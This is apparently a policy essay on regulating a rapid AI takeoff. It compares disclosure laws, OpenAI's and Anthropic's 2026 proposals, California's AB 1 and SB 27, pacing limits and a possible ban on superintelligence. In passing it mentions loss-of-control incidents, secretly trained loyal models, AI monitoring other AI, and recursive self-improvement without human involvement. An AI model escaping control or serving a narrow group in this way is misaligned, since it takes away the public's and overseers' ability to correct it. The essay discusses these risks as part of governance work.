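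As a different safeguard, Winter and Bullock suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Someone would need to test the refusals and decide what counted as illegal, and officials and companies might disagree. But this limit would make it harder for a president to replace civil servants who are reluctant to follow illegal orders with software that would carry them out.

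### Secrecy inside companies

Without disclosure, a company's leaders could concentrate power, and nobody outside the company would know there was anything to investigate. If a few executives controlled a research system far better than anyone else's, they could secretly train its successors to be loyal to them. They could then sell those models to businesses and governments, or use them to hack rivals and influence politicians.

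Marsh accepts that more AI expertise in government could lead to bad regulation or help the executive branch take control of the industry. But Marsh considers this a minor drawback, because the United States is fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. Marsh wrote this in 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and it now seems too optimistic. A president also commands an army and has powers that no company leader has.

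Even so, disclosure is the better option, because a president can already find out a great deal without it. The FTC can demand documents, and the military can question its suppliers. Marsh thinks a president could probably also use the Defense Production Act to collect detailed information about computing power. Without a disclosure law, Congress, the courts and the public would be the ones left uninformed, and they are the main checks on both presidents and companies.

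A secret alliance between a president and the leaders of an AI company would be especially dangerous. Reports that went only to the executive branch would not expose it.

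## Is disclosure enough without the power to stop a company?

A government that can only monitor a takeoff can't prevent a disaster, even if it sees one coming. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) raises this objection to California's disclosure law. Under SB 53, a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it was already selling would have to reduce that risk only if its own framework said so. ARI also found that the law has no way to verify companies' promises, sets no minimum standard for them and grants no emergency powers.

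Governments have some power to intervene. The European AI Office can keep a model off the market, and American officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. But neither power was well suited to a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research. Proposals to fill this gap range from a compulsory test that companies could ignore to a complete ban.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

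OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), would add the least power to stop a company. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The company would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

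The plan would do more to make companies' internal work visible. Certified outside assessors would periodically examine a company's internal models, its security and its progress toward recursive self-improvement, and report to CAISI. State laws require nothing so specific. But companies would have to report only incidents involving "deployed models". Unless that term includes internal deployment, the requirement would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models.

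Fatima Faisal Khan, who marked up the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks that an evaluator who can't withhold permission is mainly a well-funded source of disclosures. The advantage of denying evaluators that power is that no single official can censor a company's products. But a company could still release a model that CAISI had warned against, and paying damages afterwards would not undo a catastrophe.

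The deadline makes this worse, because CAISI would miss it most often when it was busiest. Suppose CAISI can test 10 models a year and companies release 12, so 2 go out untested. If faster research doubles releases to 24 a year, 14 go out untested. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

Khan also found that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although the rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. Such definitions can take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident companies had to report. CAISI would also develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the companies it was measuring, which would give them influence over what counted as dangerous. Because there are only about five leading companies to assess, Khan thinks government staff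 might do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry would.

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's plan. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report every six months, covering automated AI research as well as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models would publish a review.

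Anthropic also described how an agency might block a model, though it offered this as one option for legislators to consider. The agency could act in four situations:

- the company had not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place

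The agency could then fine the company, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

That second restriction would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. It would also mean that if the agency's experts thought a model was dangerous and the evaluator disagreed, the agency could not act unless it found fault with the evaluation. A company would therefore have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

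| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | CAISI, plus certified outside assessors | An independent evaluator, and eventually perhaps the government |
| Power to block a release | No | Yes, under some of the options |
| Incidents companies must report | Those involving deployed models | Includes any theft of a covered model's weights |
| State laws on the same risks | Congress should displace them once the federal framework is in place | Congress should displace them only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and only where the two overlap |

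Anthropic and OpenAI both had an interest in the outcome. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubted that the industry should write its own rules. Khan notes that OpenAI's narrow definition of safety leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which account for most AI regulation and much of its cost to companies. New companies would also have to pay for audits and evaluations while catching up with the leaders.

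But some of Anthropic's proposals would be expensive for Anthropic. It asked for fines that rise with global revenue and said that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company's self-interest is a reason to look hardest at the parts of its proposals that favour it, such as OpenAI's deadline rule.

### California's bills

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would give the state much more power than either company had proposed in June. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bills carry out the recommendations of *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November report by Governor Newsom's administration, and go further in places.

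AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. The table draws on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) (a summary by the bill's author), Mowshowitz's reading of the bill's text, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
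| Companies with the strictest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research |
| Before internal use | The company describes its own review process | The company must assess catastrophic risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Independent oversight | None required | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
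| Emergency powers | None | The state can suspend a model's training, use or release |

AB 1 would close several gaps in SB 53. It would apply the main duties based on how much a company spends, so a company with little revenue that used its best models only for research would no longer escape them. It would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. And it would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so companies would have to plan for it directly.

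The embedded evaluators may matter most. The state would assign them, and a company could not choose or dismiss them, whereas METR's access to Anthropic in 2026 depended on an invitation. Evaluators could also advise the Office of Emergency Services on whether an emergency order made sense. Without that advice, an official with an hour's notice might suspend a model that was helping to monitor a more dangerous one.

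An emergency order can stop a company only after somebody recognises an emergency. SB 27, introduced by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the speed of research in advance. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would apply from April 1, 2027, to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. The first would cap the share of computing power a company can use for that research, including training and running AI agents. The second would make a company wait before using a new model to automate frontier AI research. During the wait, the company could still sell, test and continue to train the model, and use it for safety work.

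The two limits would matter at different stages of a takeoff. Suppose a cap cuts research speed in half, and a waiting period delays the start of work on the next model by 60 days.

| Time to develop each model without limits | With the cap | With the waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 360 days | 240 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 20 days | 70 days |

The cap has more effect than the waiting period while research is fairly slow, but less once research is very fast. The example overstates the effect of the waiting period, since a company could keep working with its older models. Lifland and colleagues reach the same general conclusion from their own modelling and think the two limits work well together.

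SB 27 would also require monthly public reports on capabilities, how the company divides its computing power, and how much its employees say AI speeds up their work. These reports would contain many of the figures officials need to detect a takeoff. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on progress or require a company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety.

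The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait, so nobody can say how much it would slow research. Lifland and colleagues hope for about a year at best. They strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry that it would come too late. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace human AI researchers is May 2027, one month after the limits are due to start. California's legislative session begins in earnest on January 4 (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), which would leave less than three months to pass the bill.

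Some employees of the companies that the legislation would restrict also welcomed it, in a personal capacity. According to Mowshowitz, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped that Google would support them. Another OpenAI employee liked AB 1 but had doubts about SB 27's cap. Mowshowitz also endorsed SB 27, but a year earlier he would not have, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

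### Pacing

SB 27 is an example of pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI research so that safety work and oversight can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. Current models are capable enough to study, and Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

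*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. They include embedded evaluators, compulsory testing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal deployment. Anthropic's June framework had proposed restrictions on deployment but no power to stop training.

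As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what different delays would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
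| 14 days, throughout a takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians from a very uncertain model. Lifland also estimated that postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company can make a pause look larger than it is by stopping one activity and shifting its effort to another.

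The Institute for Progress (IFP) is more cautious in its 23 "low-regret" recommendations, so called because they should be worthwhile even if automated AI research proves harmless. IFP thinks pacing should have two steps. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would then encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, developing applications like medical tools, or making further automation safer.

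This version of pacing could still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. It could also appeal to people who disagree about takeoff, since a sceptic who expects no company to reach the threshold would lose little by agreeing. But IFP doesn't settle where the thresholds should be or how the government should encourage companies to comply. In the version published by Noahpinion, the writers say they aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They want CAISI to draft guidelines now, including on how much human oversight automated research needs, so that officials have a plan if they decide to act.

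The AI Futures Project prefers firmer limits. One option in its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) would make companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving their models. To discourage companies from disguising ordinary research as safety research, the option would also make them publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so that rivals could use any research they disguised.

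Another option is to limit risk. For example, independent assessors might estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below 1 percent a month. This would reward safer methods as well as slower ones. But the estimates would be subjective, and officials could use them against a company they disliked. A limit on computing power is cruder but treats every leading company the same way.

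### A complete ban

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Driving at 50 would still be reckless, and Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing down to about 85. Häggström's example assumes six more generations of models once recursive self-improvement takes off, so waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

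In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only after there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely. California's legislators have a narrower proposal before them, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

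Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and careful companies can build it safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, such as Plan A. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead.

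The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, pacing could provide much of what is needed. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In that case, a slowdown in one country would mainly allow time to negotiate.

A ban on superintelligence would still depend on disclosure. A company may not know in advance that its next model will be superintelligent, so officials would have to prohibit earlier steps, such as very large training runs or handing research over to AI. To enforce either rule, they would need to know what companies are doing internally.

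### Defining recursive self-improvement in law

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, so a moratorium would have to specify which parts it bans. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other, an AI would build its successor without people taking part in the process or understanding it. Most current research falls in between.

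Legislators could define the activity by its effect. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would require reports on an internal model that showed, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. That definition is broad and might already cover most leading coding models. This may be acceptable for a reporting duty, where including too much means extra paperwork, but a ban with the same definition could stop companies from using ordinary programming tools.

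Like a reporting duty, SB 27 avoids some of this problem by relying on quantities, such as how much computing power a company used and when it last changed a model's weights. But Lifland and colleagues consider the bill's definition of the waiting period somewhat vague. For example, a company might say it was using a new model to test its monitoring when the results would also help train the next model.

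### Ways around a cap

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the bill's size threshold. SB 27 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company could use smaller models for its research. They think better training methods already make a new model below the threshold stronger than the older, larger models that companies could use during a wait of several months.

That depends on very fast progress. If methods become nine times as efficient in a year, a model just below the threshold would match a nine-month-old model trained with about 5 × 10²⁵ operations (9^0.75 ≈ 5.2). The largest training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations, so that gain alone would not be enough to match the largest models. A company might make up the difference by training the small model on the outputs of an older, larger one. Legislators could close this loophole by removing the size threshold for companies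 that SB 27 already covers.

Companies can also manipulate the measure of computing power, because each can choose how to count operations. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half for customers. If the customers' half runs in a simpler number format that allows twice as many operations, research accounts for only a third of the total (1 / (1 + 2)), and the company could meet a 35 percent cap on research without reassigning any chips.

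A company could also let start-ups use its models for AI research and then buy the results. The start-ups' work would not count toward the company's cap or be subject to the wait. An embedded evaluator might notice this, but SB 27 doesn't require independent verification of the monthly reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the state would depend heavily on whistleblowers and the companies' own figures.

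The penalties might still deter cheating. The maximum fine per violation per day would be the greater of $1 million and a share of global annual revenue. The bill leaves the share blank. At 0.1 percent, a company with $50 billion in revenue would risk $50 million a day for each violation, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

### Companies and countries outside the law

California has unusual power over AI because several leading companies are based there. But a company could move its research elsewhere, and a rival in another state or country might gain by continuing at full speed. IFP warns that rules for American companies alone could disadvantage them against Chinese ones.

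The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American research would also slow China to some extent. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American models, and spies may steal American methods and weights. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. Chinese companies could still do their own research, though, and their progress would matter more the longer an American slowdown lasted.

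Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while negotiating about safety. In September 2026 the two governments took the small step of agreeing to a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying a real limit on research without exposing either side's secrets. It warns that without this technology, what is called "pacing" could turn out to be a complete pause.

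Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

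The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China and the European Union all belong to it. A shared commitment to disclose incidents would make a company less likely to gain by moving to a country that didn't require disclosure. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and leaders usually agree on them at a summit late in the year, which would be too late to prepare if AI takes over most AI research in mid-2027. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. If other governments waited in the same way, the compact could delay the national laws needed to enforce it.

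### Does transparency lead to stronger rules?

Supporters of stronger rules disagree about whether disclosure laws make those rules more likely. A weak law can be a first step, or it can let legislators say they have dealt with the problem.

SB 53 began as a compromise after a stronger bill failed, and legislators weakened it further, so at that stage transparency was replacing stronger rules. According to the California State Assembly, they tried to reduce opposition by removing the independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and taking away the attorney general's power to adjust the law through regulations.

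Fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, AB 1 proposed to restore independent oversight and lower the threshold for the strictest duties. Legislators could build on the definitions, reporting channels and responsible agency that SB 53 had established. Attitudes had also changed. In June, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and in December Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that governments needed to define the limits of safe AI development in law during 2027.

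The reports SB 53 requires probably did little to change the debate. Bauer-Kahan points out that much of what people know about the recent loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. Those incidents, and Anthropic's disclosures about how fast its research was moving, had more influence than anything SB 53 is publicly known to have required. Disclosure can lead to stronger rules if it reveals something alarming, but a law that lets companies leave out the alarming parts can just as easily reassure legislators.

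A federal law could still make transparency a substitute for stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report incidents within 72 hours. These reports would help federal officials notice a takeoff. But if Congress required only this kind of reporting and also adopted the Great American AI Act's three-year ban on state rules, the ban could block much of AB 1 and SB 27 before they had any effect.

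Amodei says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). OpenAI wants a single national framework to replace state rules on the same risks. Khan's warning about timing applies here because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace them.
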